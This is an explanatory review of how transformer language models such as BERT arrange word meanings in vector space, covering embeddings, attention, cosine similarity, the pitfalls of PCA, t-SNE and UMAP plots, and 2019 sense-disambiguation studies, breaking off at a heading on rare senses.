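# How transformer language models arrange meaning in space: visualisation and probing studies since 2019

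## How a language model turns words into points in space

A language model is a neural network that learns, from large amounts of text, to predict missing or upcoming words. A network can only do arithmetic, so a transformer, the design behind most current language models, represents every word in a text as a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Such a list is called a vector, and a vector that stands for a word is called an embedding. The numbers work as coordinates. Two numbers fix a point on a map, three fix a point in a room, and 768 fix a point in a space nobody can picture. Distances and angles in that space still follow the same formulas.

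In 2019 researchers plotted the vectors inside BERT, a transformer Google released in 2018, and different meanings of the same word seemed to appear in different places. Later studies have tested that impression in many ways, with mixed results. To follow them, a reader needs to know where the vectors come from and how to measure whether two of them are close.

### One vector per word

The idea that a word's surroundings reveal its meaning is older than neural networks. In *Distributional Structure*, Harris (1954) observed that "oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in almost the same sentences, while "oculist" and "lawyer" share far fewer. He concluded that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution", where a word's distribution is the sum of the settings in which it occurs. This is the distributional hypothesis. Textbooks usually cite Harris alongside the British linguist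 J. R. Firth, who wrote "you shall know a word by the company it keeps", but Brunila and LaViolette, in *What company do words keep?*, find that the two men had quite divergent theories of meaning.

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced word2vec, a fast program that applies the hypothesis. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) explains a common version. Every word starts with a random vector, and the program then works through a large body of text. When it reaches "apricot" in "a tablespoon of apricot jam", it adjusts the vectors to raise the dot product of "apricot" and "jam" (the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers). It also lowers the dot product of "apricot" with a few words drawn at random, such as "aardvark" and "seven". After millions of these adjustments, words that appear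 in similar contexts end up near each other because their vectors have been adjusted in similar ways.

A direction in the resulting space can also correspond to a relationship a linguist would recognise. The step from an adjective to its superlative, for example, is roughly the same for different adjectives. Subtracting the vector for "big" from the vector for "biggest" and adding the vector for "small" gives a point whose closest word, excluding those three, is often "smallest". Mikolov and colleagues compared two of their methods on such questions, using 640-dimensional vectors. The method that did better on questions of meaning, such as matching a city to its country, got 55% of them exactly right, and it got 59% of the grammatical questions right. In both cases, the search excluded the words in the question.

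These embeddings are static, meaning that each word has the same vector in every text. This is awkward for a word like "bank", whose single vector has to represent both riversides and lenders. Harris had already warned that one cannot assume a word has "a single or central meaning", or even a coherent range of meanings.

### Following "bank" through a transformer

A transformer also begins with a static vector for each word, then alters it to fit the sentence. When BERT processes "She sat on the bank of the river", for example, it adjusts the vector for "bank" using the surrounding words, such as "river".

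The first step is to split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). A common word like "bank" is one token, and a rare word is split into several. Each token has an entry in a table of learned vectors, so at this stage "bank" has the same vector in every sentence. *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations* (2020) gives the example of "suit", whose vector in BERT's table mixes the garment, the lawsuit and the verb meaning "to be convenient".

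Even this starting table has some order. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, used an algorithm to divide the 50,265 input vectors of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, into 200 groups. Reading through the groups, they found that many held only word fragments or symbols, but 67 had a clear common theme, such as body parts, clothing, countries or words for smell. This shows that the vectors carry a good deal of meaning before the model has used any context. It isn't evidence that they form separate clumps, because the algorithm returns 200 groups whether or not there are gaps between them.

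BERT adds a second vector to the token's vector to represent its position in the text, because nothing else in the design records word order. It adds a third to mark whether the token belongs to the first or second of two passages, since BERT was trained on passage pairs. The sum of the three is the input vector. Two occurrences of "bank" can therefore have different input vectors because of where they appear, even if they mean the same thing.

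The sum then passes through a stack of layers, each of which uses an operation called attention to mix information between words. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, defines attention as a weighted sum. The layer multiplies each word's current vector by three learned tables of numbers to produce three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update "bank", the layer takes the dot product of the query for "bank" with the key of every word in the sentence, including "bank", and divides each result by the square root of the number of entries in the key. It then turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. In a three-word sentence, scores of 2, 1 and 0 would give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Finally, the layer multiplies each word's value by its weight and adds the results, so if "river" has a large weight,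 a large share of the total comes from "river".

BERT's smaller version runs this attention step 12 times in parallel in every layer, each with its own learned tables, and combines the results. The layer then adds the combined result to the incoming vector rather than replacing it. Next, a small network processes each position separately, and the layer adds that output too. The layer rescales the vector after each addition.

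The result is a contextual embedding, the vector a model computes for one occurrence of a word in one text, at a given layer. Many papers call it a "hidden state". Word2vec has one vector per word type, the item one would look up in a dictionary, whereas BERT has one per occurrence per layer. Our single "bank" therefore receives 12 contextual embeddings in BERT-base, the smaller version, each with 768 numbers. BERT-large has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per embedding. A claim about a word's position in BERT is incomplete unless it specifies the layer.

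### Encoders and decoders

BERT is an encoder, so its attention for "bank" can draw on words to the left and right. GPT and Llama are decoders, and their attention draws only on the word itself and what comes before it. In "The bank was muddy" and "The bank was closed", a decoder gives "bank" identical embeddings at every layer, because the text up to that point is identical. Only the vectors of later words can carry the information about mud. In an encoder, the two embeddings of "bank" can differ from the first layer on. Researchers looking for word senses in a decoder therefore have to put the clue before the word or measure the vectors of later words.

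BERT is also trained differently from a decoder, which learns to predict the next word. Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of them with a placeholder, and trained BERT to recover the originals from the words on both sides. The training text was about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. It had no labels for word senses, so any arrangement by sense is a by-product of learning to fill in the blanks.

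Encoders are small by current standards. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, compare a large multilingual encoder, which has 550 million adjustable numbers, with a version of Llama 3 that has 405 billion. They add that embeddings from models trained like BERT seem to work particularly well for representing words. Much of the evidence on the geometry of meaning comes from such models, and researchers need to test separately whether it applies to large decoders.

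### Measuring closeness

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. To compute it, take the dot product and divide by the lengths of both vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The length of a vector a, written |a|, is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points, calculated as the length of the difference between their vectors.

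Suppose a model used only three numbers per word and gave these invented vectors to three uses of "bank":

- A, "the bank approved the loan": (2, 1, 2)
- B, "the bank raised its interest rates": (6, 2, 3)
- C, "the bank of the river": (−1, 2, 2)

The vectors A, B and C have lengths 3, 7 and 3. For A and B the dot product is 2×6 + 1×2 + 2×3 = 20, and 20 divided by 3×7 gives 0.95. For A and C it is 2×(−1) + 1×2 + 2×2 = 4, and 4 divided by 3×3 gives 0.44. For B and C it is 6×(−1) + 2×2 + 3×2 = 4, and 4 divided by 7×3 gives 0.19.

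| Pair | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (both financial) | 0.95 | 4.24 |
| A and C (financial, river) | 0.44 | 3.16 |
| B and C (financial, river) | 0.19 | 7.07 |

A point's nearest neighbour is the other point closest to it, and for A the answer depends on the measure. By cosine it is B, the other financial use. By Euclidean distance it is C, the river, because B's vector points in nearly the same direction as A's but is much longer. Scaling every vector to length 1 removes the difference, since the squared distance then equals 2 − 2cos(a, b). Researchers mostly use cosine, but the choice of measure can affect a result. A cosine of 0.95 is notable only if unrelated words score far lower, and in real models they often do not.

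With more occurrences, one can study semantic neighbourhoods. A semantic neighbourhood is the set of points nearest to a given point, when those points share a meaning. One can also summarise a group by its centroid, the average of its vectors. The centroid of the two financial uses, A and B, is (4, 1.5, 2.5). Suppose a fourth use, "the bank refused her a mortgage", is at (2, 2, 1). Its cosine is 0.91 with the financial centroid and 0.44 with the single river vector, so a program that picks the closest centroid would correctly label it financial. Several of the sense tests on BERT are essentially this calculation with more numbers.

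A probe is a simple model that researchers train on the embeddings, with the right answers supplied, to find out whether the embeddings contain some piece of information. It might learn a weight for each of the 768 numbers so that the weighted total is high for nouns and low for verbs. If this works on words the probe did not train on, the embeddings contain the information, though the language model may not use it. A probe with enough freedom can also find patterns that come more from the probe than from the space. Mickus, Paperno and colleagues (2019), in *What do you mean, BERT?*, avoided learned probes for that reason and measured distances directly.

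### Who decides what counts as a sense

To test whether a word's senses have their own places in the space, researchers need to know which sense each occurrence has. Most studies of English use WordNet and SemCor for this. WordNet is an electronic dictionary that lists numbered senses for each word. "Mouse", for instance, has one entry for the rodent and another for the device that moves a cursor. SemCor is a collection of ordinary text in which annotators marked words with their WordNet senses. For example, they labelled "went" as moving from one place to another in "went to London", and as entering a specified state in "went prone on his stomach".

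Some distinctions between senses are plain, like the one between the two banks, but others are fine. Mickus and colleagues give the example of "bank" as a company and "bank" as a building. A model that puts these two senses close together has not obviously made a mistake, though a test based on a list of senses may count it as one. SemCor also has too few examples of most senses to draw much of a map. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, had 33,362 senses in their training data. When they kept only words with at least two senses, each occurring at least twice, 8,542 were left.

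### The question that 2019 posed

With static embeddings, it was fairly clear that similar words should lie close together. Contextual embeddings give every occurrence of a word its own vector, which also carries traces of position, grammar and neighbouring words, so a vector's location may no longer follow meaning. Mickus and colleagues set a strict standard, under which only differences relevant to meaning should move a word's vector. Coenen and colleagues were more hopeful, starting from the idea that the vector might capture the particular shade of meaning a word has in its sentence.

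This work and the older work on word2vec led to five claims, some of which can be true while others are false. For example, word senses could occupy distinct regions without forming separate clusters, just as France and Belgium are distinct regions on a map with no gap between them.

- Sense regions: each sense of a word predominates in its own part of the space, so that the position of an occurrence is enough to tell which sense it has.
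- Sense clusters: the occurrences of each sense form a dense group with a sparser gap around it, which an algorithm could find without any labels.
- Similarity as distance: the closer two embeddings lie, the more alike people judge the meanings to be.
- Separate subspaces: meaning and grammar occupy different flat slices of the space, each with fewer dimensions than the whole, as a sheet of paper is a two-dimensional slice of a room.
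- Concept directions: there are straight lines along which a concept, such as size or pleasantness, becomes steadily more present.

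## What two-dimensional plots of these points can and cannot show

A contextual embedding from BERT-base has 768 coordinates, while a flat plot has two. The best-known pictures from 2019, of the words "die" and "bank", are projection plots. A program makes such a plot by computing a two-dimensional arrangement of the points that keeps some, but not all, of their original geometry. For example, up to 769 points can all be the same distance from one another in 768 dimensions, but at most three can be in two dimensions. PCA, t-SNE and UMAP, the methods researchers mostly use, each lose different information, so what a reader can conclude from a gap between two coloured clumps depends on the method.

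### PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the centroid from every vector, then finds the direction along which the points vary most. It then finds the direction at right angles to the first that captures the most remaining variation. A point's positions along these two directions become its coordinates on the page. No other projection onto a plane keeps more of the variance, as de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) explain in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*. The earliest PCA plot they could find, from 1960, shows the shell measurements of 48 turtles.

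A PCA plot projects the points onto two directions, which can shorten the distances between them but never lengthen them. A gap in the plot therefore exists in the full space too, though it may be small beside the variation in the other 766 directions. Two senses that overlap in the plot may still differ along a direction it leaves out. Readers need to know what share of the variance the two axes cover.

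A few very long vectors can also make a PCA plot hard to read, because they stretch the axes until all the other points bunch together. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, found that the first token of a text usually has such a vector in LLaMa's middle layers, almost regardless of which token it is. They left the first token out of most of their plots, and in some they also scaled every vector to length 1.

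### t-SNE

The name t-SNE stands for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding. The method aims to keep neighbours together, and it gives up on reproducing distances. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the procedure. For each point i, the program converts distances into neighbour probabilities:

p(j|i) = exp(−d(i,j)² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d(i,k)² / 2σᵢ²)

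Here d(i,j) is the distance between i and j in the full space, and the sum covers every point k except i. Points near i get high probabilities, distant points get probabilities close to zero, and the probabilities for each i add up to 1.

The width σᵢ controls how quickly the probability falls with distance, and the program sets it separately for each point. The user chooses a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have (a common default is 30). The program then adjusts σᵢ until the probabilities for point i are about as spread out as they would be over that many equally likely neighbours. Points in crowded areas therefore get smaller widths than isolated points. Dense and sparse groups can look much alike in the plot as a result, so the size of a clump doesn't reliably show how varied its members are.

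The program next combines the two probabilities for each pair, dividing by twice the number of points so that the total over all pairs is 1:

P(i,j) = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

It gives each point a position on the page and computes a matching set of values, Q(i,j), from the page distances. For these it uses the curve 1 / (1 + distance²), which falls off more slowly. Finally, it shifts the points in small steps to reduce the mismatch between the two sets:

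KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i,j) × log(P(i,j) / Q(i,j))

Because P multiplies each term, placing true neighbours far apart adds a large penalty. The exact distance between points that were not neighbours barely affects the total, so the gap between two clumps in a plot has little meaning. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers commonly interpret these gaps anyway.

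### Two datasets, one plot

A small example shows what else a plot can lose. The word "bank" occurs six times, three times in the financial sense and three times in the river sense. The squared distance is 1 between occurrences with the same sense and 4 between occurrences with different senses. Setting 2σ² to 1 for one of the financial occurrences keeps the arithmetic easy. That occurrence's two same-sense neighbours each contribute e⁻¹, or 0.368, and the three river occurrences each contribute e⁻⁴, or 0.018. The total is 0.791, so each same-sense neighbour gets a probability of 0.465 and each river occurrence gets 0.023.

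Adding 100 to every squared distance makes them 101 and 104. Every term in the formula's numerator and denominator gains the same factor of e⁻¹⁰⁰, which cancels. The cancellation happens at any width, so the perplexity setting leads to the same σ as before. The program then works with identical numbers and can draw an identical plot.

| | Squared distances 1 and 4 | Squared distances 101 and 104 |
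|---|---|---|
| Probability of each same-sense neighbour | 0.465 | 0.465 |
| Probability of each other-sense neighbour | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Between-group distance ÷ within-group distance | 2 | 1.01 |
| Silhouette score | 0.5 | 0.015 |

The silhouette score measures how well separated groups are. A point's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other points in its group and b is its average distance to the points in the nearest other group. A score near 1 means tight groups that are far apart, and 0 means no separation. If the squared distance is 101 between two financial occurrences of "bank" and 104 between a financial occurrence and a river one, the river occurrence is less than 2% further away.

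Real embeddings could easily contain something like this constant. If every vector has independent variation in hundreds of dimensions, perhaps from its position or the words around it, that variation adds a similar amount to every squared distance. Bergam and colleagues accept that ignoring the constant may usefully filter out noise. A t-SNE plot of "bank" could correctly show that the vectors differ consistently by sense, yet greatly exaggerate how much of the distance between them is due to sense.

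### What the proof establishes

Earlier mathematical work had shown that t-SNE draws clusters when the data contain round, well-separated ones. Bergam and colleagues proved that a clustered plot does not imply clustered data. For any dataset divided into groups and any fraction ε between 0 and 1, there is another dataset whose silhouette score is ε times as large and which has exactly the same set of possible t-SNE plots at every perplexity. Even a plot with a perfect score of 1 can come from data with a score arbitrarily close to zero. They also built such a counterpart to a dataset of gene measurements from 2,638 cells. The counterpart's points were nearly equidistant, but its plot was very hard to tell from the original plot.

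The impostor keeps the ranking of the distances, so every point still has the same nearest neighbours, and the plot misleads only about how much nearer they are than other points. An exact impostor can need almost as many dimensions as there are points. BERT-base has 768 dimensions, which is enough for 769 occurrences. Many plots of a single word have no more points than that, but a plot of a whole corpus does. Running PCA before t-SNE, as many researchers do, breaks the exact match, but in tests on 1,000 artificial points, data with very different silhouette scores still gave similar plots after PCA.

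Another theorem shows that any two t-SNE plots, however different, can come from two datasets whose squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage. Bergam and colleagues produced strikingly different plots from 200 equidistant points by changing the squared distances by no more than about 1%. Points in high-dimensional data are often nearly equidistant.

t-SNE also shows outliers poorly. Because each point's probabilities must add up to 1, even a very remote point must have neighbours. Bergam and colleagues proved that, in a large dataset, the gap t-SNE draws between one point and the rest can't be much more than 3.3 times the width of the rest (or 3.3 units, if the rest are less than one unit wide). In practice the gap rarely exceeded 0.2 times that width. In a set of financial records, PCA kept most of the fraudulent users visibly apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with everyone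 else.

Conversely, one badly placed point can hide clusters that exist. The researchers drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clumps. When they added one point at the centroid, the clumps disappeared. In so many dimensions, the centroid is closer to most points than those points are to each other, so it became the nearest neighbour of nearly all of them.

They repeated both tests on RoBERTa embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, with one vector per article. Adding 220 points designed to bridge the topics could halve the plot's silhouette score. Adding 1,100 distant outliers did not damage the topic clusters, because t-SNE placed the outliers among the articles. The researchers built the bridging points to disrupt the plot, so the experiment does not estimate how often ordinary text would do the same.

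### UMAP

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) also works from neighbours, but it builds an explicit network first. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, describe two phases. In the first, the program finds the k nearest neighbours of each point, usually 15, and gives each link a weight:

w(i→j) = exp(−max(0, d(i,j) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

Here ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, so that neighbour gets a weight of 1 however far away it is. The program sets σᵢ so that the weights from i add up to log₂ k, which is 3.9 when k is 15. If the link from i to j has weight a and the link back has weight b, the combined weight is a + b − ab. For example, weights of 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.9.

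The second phase lays the network out on the page. The program usually computes a rough starting arrangement from the network. It then repeatedly pulls linked points together, in proportion to their weights, and pushes each point away from a random sample of others, taking smaller and smaller steps. The user can change how tightly the points pack through a setting called min_dist, so tight clumps in a UMAP plot partly reflect that choice. McInnes and colleagues regard the setting as essentially aesthetic.

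With k set to 5, UMAP gives same-sense links in the "bank" example a weight of 1 and other links a weight of 0.11, whether the squared distances are 1 and 4 or 101 and 104. Its plots therefore can't distinguish the two cases either. Real data contain many different distances, so the match is only approximate. When Bergam and colleagues ran UMAP on the cell data and their impostor, the clumps looked much the same but appeared in different places. Adding a single point distorted UMAP's plots less than t-SNE's, though adding several could change the shape of the clusters considerably. UMAP also tended to place distant outliers deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE left them at the edge.

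McInnes and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in UMAP. Its axes have no meaning, its layout favours local distances over long ones, and it can find structure in pure noise. Its shortcuts can also give poor results with fewer than 500 points, which is a concern for plots of word senses because few words occur 500 times in a text collection with sense labels.

### Running it again

UMAP uses random numbers, so two runs on the same data can differ. One test is to run it many times and see which features persist. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) did this for 31 datasets, with 1,000 runs for most of the smaller ones. Stability varied widely, and for one set of artificial circles, even the number of visible clusters changed between runs.

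UMAP drew false dense and sparse patches when given a single bell-shaped cloud of points in three dimensions, which has no clusters. The patches were almost the same in every run, so consistency between runs is weak evidence that a pattern is real. Changing the data slightly is a better test. Adding 1% or 5% random noise before each run, and taking each point's median position across runs, reduced the false patches without much loss of quality on average.

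After a reviewer raised the problem, Ning and colleagues checked their own UMAP plots, which compared outputs from the attention step with outputs from the small network that follows it in each layer. They fitted UMAP on 100,000 vectors and plotted 500,000 others. For GPT-2, the plots were very stable, and the two kinds of output separated every time.

Ning and colleagues found the same separation between parts of the network in every LLaMa plot. In three of the six runs they show, however, a few outliers squeezed the main cloud into a smaller area, once severely. One outlier was the full stop at the end of a recipe title, and others were mostly vertical bars from a different text. UMAP drew the two kinds almost on top of each other, although their cosine similarity was only 0.08. A full day of adjusting the settings didn't remove the problem. These runs are good evidence that UMAP can reliably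 show a large difference, but word senses may be much harder to separate than parts of the network.

### Scoring a plot

Trustworthiness measures whether points that are neighbours on the page are also neighbours in the full space. For each point, the calculation looks for intruders, meaning points among its k nearest on the page that are not among its k nearest in the full space. The penalty depends on how far down the true ranking the intruder comes:

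T(k) = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] × Σᵢ Σⱼ (rᵢ(j) − k)

The inner sum covers the intruders j for point i, and rᵢ(j) is the true rank of j among i's neighbours. With 10 points and k = 2, one intruder with a true rank of 7 adds a penalty of 5, and the score falls from 1 to 0.96. A companion measure, continuity, penalises the opposite error, where the plot fails to place a point's true neighbours near it.

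Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, used UMAP to plot emotions such as joy and anger, with one point for each emotion. They measured the distance between two emotions by the accuracy of a probe trained on a model's hidden states for Reddit comments to tell the two apart. They tried every neighbour setting from 3 to 12 and kept the one with the highest trustworthiness.

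They then compared the result with multidimensional scaling, which arranges points so that distances on the page match the original distances as closely as possible. Both methods grouped positive emotions together and negative emotions together. As an outside check, they rotated and scaled each layout to fit human ratings of how pleasant and how intense each emotion is, then compared that fit with the fit for shuffled labels. The UMAP layouts matched the ratings better than chance in 41 of 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B but in only 10 of 32 layers of Mistral-7B, compared with 17 for multidimensional scaling in Mistral-7B. The agreement with human ratings is stronger evidence than the trustworthiness scores because, with about 20 emotions or fewer in these two models, 12 neighbours is more than half of all the points.

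Trustworthiness also doesn't measure how large distances are, because it uses only their ranks. Adding 100 to every squared distance doesn't change the ranks, so both versions of the "bank" data would get the same score for the same plot. A high score supports a claim about which points are neighbours, but it can't show that there is a wide gap between groups.

When labels are available, researchers can also look for the stage at which a cluster was lost or broken. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) examines the network of neighbours before the program lays it out. It defines precision as the share of a point's total link weight that goes to points with the same label. It defines recall as the share of same-label points that the point links to, either directly or, in a looser version, through a chain of same-label points.

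Van der Hoorn and colleagues tested the measures on three clear clusters of 50 points each, using t-SNE. At a perplexity of 2, precision was perfect but recall was very low, and the plot broke each cluster into many fragments. At 68, both were perfect. At 149, precision fell to 0.37 because most of the link weight joined different clusters. In another test, on brain fibres, one UMAP run split a class in two with a different class in between, while a second run with the same settings did not. The network linked the whole class together, so the layout phase had caused the split. The measures are good for diagnosis, but van der Hoorn and colleagues also use them to choose settings that bring out the expected classes. A researcher who does that can't treat finding those classes in the plot as an independent discovery.

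### Plots that show their own errors

If a program projects each layer separately, a point may move from one layer's plot to the next because the embedding changed or because the projection did. In *LayerFlow* (2025), Sevastjanova, Gerling and colleagues built a tool that shows BERT's layers side by side and links each occurrence of a word from one plot to the next. It offers PCA, UMAP and Aligned UMAP, a version of UMAP for related datasets such as successive layers. Users can draw lines between true nearest neighbours, outline clusters found in the full space, and colour points by how badly the plot distorts their surroundings.

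A computational linguist tried the tool on three ambiguous words, and neither PCA nor Aligned UMAP was better for all three. For "strike", PCA put many true neighbours in different clumps, while Aligned UMAP produced three groups that largely matched the full space. For "cell", PCA did better. Its horizontal axis separated phones from the other senses, and in some layers its vertical axis separated biological cells from prison cells. For "post", Aligned UMAP produced distinct clumps in the early layers even though nearly all the points were very similar in the full space, and the lines showed many nearest neighbours in different clumps. The sense labels came from another BERT-based model, so they are a weaker check than human labels.

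### Before a plot counts as evidence

Critics have compared interpreting these plots to reading tea leaves, and some want researchers to stop using them. De Bodt and colleagues, a group of 21 researchers that includes McInnes, defend the plots as a way to find things nobody was looking for, such as the clusters of retracted papers their own plots have exposed. They argue that a plot should suggest a hypothesis, which researchers then test by other means.

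For example, in *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) used UMAP to plot how strongly each attention unit in a small language model affects each prediction, and noticed an unexpected group of spaces and line breaks. They then tracked the underlying numbers through training and repeated the analysis on three more models trained from different random starts.

If a UMAP plot of 300 occurrences of "bank" shows two clumps, one for each sense, the researcher should report the model, the layer and every setting, then repeat the plot with other random seeds, other neighbour settings and a little added noise. The researcher can also generate 300 artificial points from a single bell-shaped cloud with the same centroid and the same spread in each direction, and plot them in the same way. If these points form clumps too, the clumps in the real plot are weak evidence that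 the model separates the two senses. A trustworthiness score and a PCA plot of the same vectors can expose other distortions.

The decisive test uses all 768 dimensions, and the choice of test depends on the claim. To show that the senses occupy different regions, the researcher can check whether the nearest labelled neighbours of a new occurrence predict its sense. To show that the senses form clusters, the researcher needs an algorithm that finds the gap between them without seeing the labels. The silhouette score in the full space also has to be well above the score for the artificial cloud when the same algorithm divides it.

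## Whether a word's sense can be read from its position

If each sense of a word has its own region, it should be possible to identify the sense of a new occurrence of "bank" by comparing its position with those of labelled occurrences. This is a form of word sense disambiguation, the task of assigning an occurrence of a word to one of the senses listed in a dictionary. Two research groups tried it with BERT's vectors in 2019, and both published plots alongside their scores.

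### The plot of "die"

Coenen and colleagues built an interactive tool that draws its sentences from the introductions of English Wikipedia articles. They left out the rest of each article because the text there was often fragmentary. When a user types in a word, the tool retrieves 1,000 sentences containing it and runs them through BERT-base. It then takes the word's contextual embedding in each sentence, from a layer the user picks, and plots the 1,000 points with UMAP.

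Their best-known example is "die". The points form three well-separated groups, one for each meaning. Within the group about death, sentences are arranged roughly by how many people die.

The sentences had no sense labels, and Coenen and colleagues wrote the plot's captions themselves. Readers can therefore see that the groups make sense, but not how many points are in the wrong group. UMAP can also show a wide gap between groups that differ only slightly. The gradation by number of deaths is even weaker evidence, because Coenen and colleagues reported no measurement of it. They presented the plot as exploratory and then tested the idea quantitatively.

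### Picking the nearest centroid

The test follows a procedure used earlier by ELMo's developers. ELMo, a slightly older model, produces contextual embeddings with recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time. Coenen and colleagues computed a centroid for each word sense in SemCor, and their program assigns each new occurrence of a word the sense with the closest centroid. If the word never appears in SemCor, the program assigns its most common sense.

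They ran this on a standard collection of English test texts and scored it with F1, which combines the share of answers that are right with the share of items answered correctly. For a program that answers every item, F1 is the percentage correct.

BERT's vectors scored 71.1, ELMo's scored 70.1, and always guessing the most common sense scored 64.8. Coenen and colleagues called this a strong signal that the embeddings represent word senses. The signal is clear, but the 6.3-point gain over guessing is modest. Using BERT's vectors lowers the error rate from about 35% to about 29%, which removes a little under a fifth of the errors. The one-point lead over ELMo also gives little reason to think that BERT arranges senses much better than its predecessor.

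Part of the problem is that SemCor has too few examples of many senses to give them reliable centroids. A dataset with more examples per sense would be a fairer test of BERT.

### Moving a word by changing its sentence

If context determines where a word lands, a change of context should move it. Coenen and colleagues took 25,096 pairs of sentences from SemCor in which the same word has two different senses, such as "went" in "went to London" and in "went prone on his stomach". For each sentence, the matching centroid is the average vector for the sense the word has there. The opposing centroid is the average for the sense it has in the other sentence. The similarity ratio compares the two:

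similarity ratio = cos(word, matching centroid) / cos(word, opposing centroid)

If "went" has a cosine of 0.83 with its matching centroid and 0.58 with the opposing one, the ratio of the two is 1.43. A ratio below 1 means the word lies closer to the wrong sense, and Coenen and colleagues counted such a word as misclassified.

In BERT's final layer, the average ratio was 1.43 when each sentence stood alone. Joining the two sentences with "and" lowered it to 1.28, and also lowered the ratio at every other layer. The share of misplaced words in the final layer rose from 2.43% to 8.23%. Joining a random sentence instead did not change the ratios.

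Adding a random sentence, as a control, also made the text longer and gave BERT more words to attend to, but it had no effect, so neither of those changes can explain the drop. The cause must be something about a sentence that uses the same word in another sense. This is narrower than Coenen and colleagues' conclusion that words "indiscriminately absorb meaning from all neighbors", since a random sentence also supplies plenty of neighbours. Perhaps attention mixes the two occurrences of the repeated word with each other, but the experiment didn't test that.

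The error rate of 2.43% is far lower than the 29% in the disambiguation test because the choice here was between only two senses, and because each centroid was an average over all occurrences of a sense in SemCor, which would include the sentence under test. The rise in errors is therefore more informative than the starting figure. It shows that a word's position responds to evidence about its sense, and that misleading evidence can move it closer to the wrong centroid. Even so, almost 92% of the words in the joined sentences stayed closer to the right one.

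### Nearest neighbours

In *Does BERT Make Any Sense?* (2019), Wiedemann, Remus and colleagues compared each new occurrence of a word with individual labelled occurrences instead of centroids. Their program finds the k labelled occurrences of the same word with the highest cosine similarity and takes a vote among their senses. A frequent sense could win most votes just by having more examples, so they capped k at the number of examples of the word's rarest sense. This method lets a researcher read the sentences that decided each answer.

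One study compared BERT-large with ELMo and with Flair, a system whose recurrent networks read text character by character. For BERT, it joined the last four layers end to end, which gives 4,096 numbers per occurrence of a word. Each test occurrence was then given the sense of its nearest labelled neighbour. On Senseval-3, which tests 57 words and has plenty of examples, this gave the right sense 68.8% of the time with Flair, 70.7% with ELMo and 78.6% with BERT, a lead of about eight points over ELMo.

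"Does BERT Make Any Sense?" (Wiedemann et al., 2019) uses t-SNE to plot six senses of "bank" from the Senseval-3 training data. In Flair's plot, most senses are scattered throughout. The main senses are slightly more separate in ELMo's plot. In BERT's plot, some senses form distinct clumps, and the others mostly occupy different parts of the larger clumps. t-SNE can exaggerate such contrasts, but the paper's word-sense disambiguation scores rank the three models in the same order.

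Wiedemann and colleagues then tried many values of k with BERT. The table gives the best score on each test. Choosing k this way slightly inflates the scores, though using a single neighbour scores almost as well.

| Test | Always the commonest sense | BERT's nearest neighbours | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senseval-2, selected words | 54.8 | 76.5 | 66.9 |
| Senseval-3, selected words | 59.0 | 80.1 | 73.4 |
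| SemEval-2007, all words, broad senses | 70.9 | 81.2 | 90.6 |
| SemEval-2007, all words, fine senses | 48.4 | 60.9 | 71.4 |

On the two tests of selected words, the nearest-neighbour method beat the baseline of always guessing a word's most common sense by more than 20 points and set new records. These tests come with their own training examples, averaging 11 per sense in Senseval-2 and 33 in Senseval-3. The all-words tests have no training set, so the labelled examples had to come from SemCor, which averages about 7 per sense, or from WordNet's definitions. Both sources differ a good deal from the test texts. On the all-words tests, the method still beat the baseline by 10 to 12 points but scored well below the best trained system.

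That system was a neural network that took BERT's embeddings as input. It also had more training data and a simplified list of senses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the network. But it suggests that the vectors contain more information about senses than distance alone reveals. Cosine similarity counts every difference between two vectors, whether or not it relates to sense, while a trained network can learn which differences matter. Wiedemann and colleagues say that the embeddings don't form neat spheres, and that senses may be separable by a boundary too complicated for nearest neighbours to follow.

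Two occurrences of a word can be neighbours for reasons other than a shared sense. In one of their examples, a sentence in which a marine tells someone to get down behind a "grass bank" is matched with one about guns along a "river bank". WordNet treats these as different senses, a ridge and a slope. The shared military setting apparently mattered more than the phrase, because other sentences in the data contained "grass bank" but were not the match. *Assessing the Significance of Encoded Information* (2024) similarly found that context features unrelated to a word's sense can determine whether its occurrences look alike, even when the sentences contain clear clues to the sense.

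Another match counted as an error may be correct. The program matched one company's "land bank" with another's, and both seem to mean a stock of land, but the annotators had labelled one of them as a financial institution.

### Rare senses

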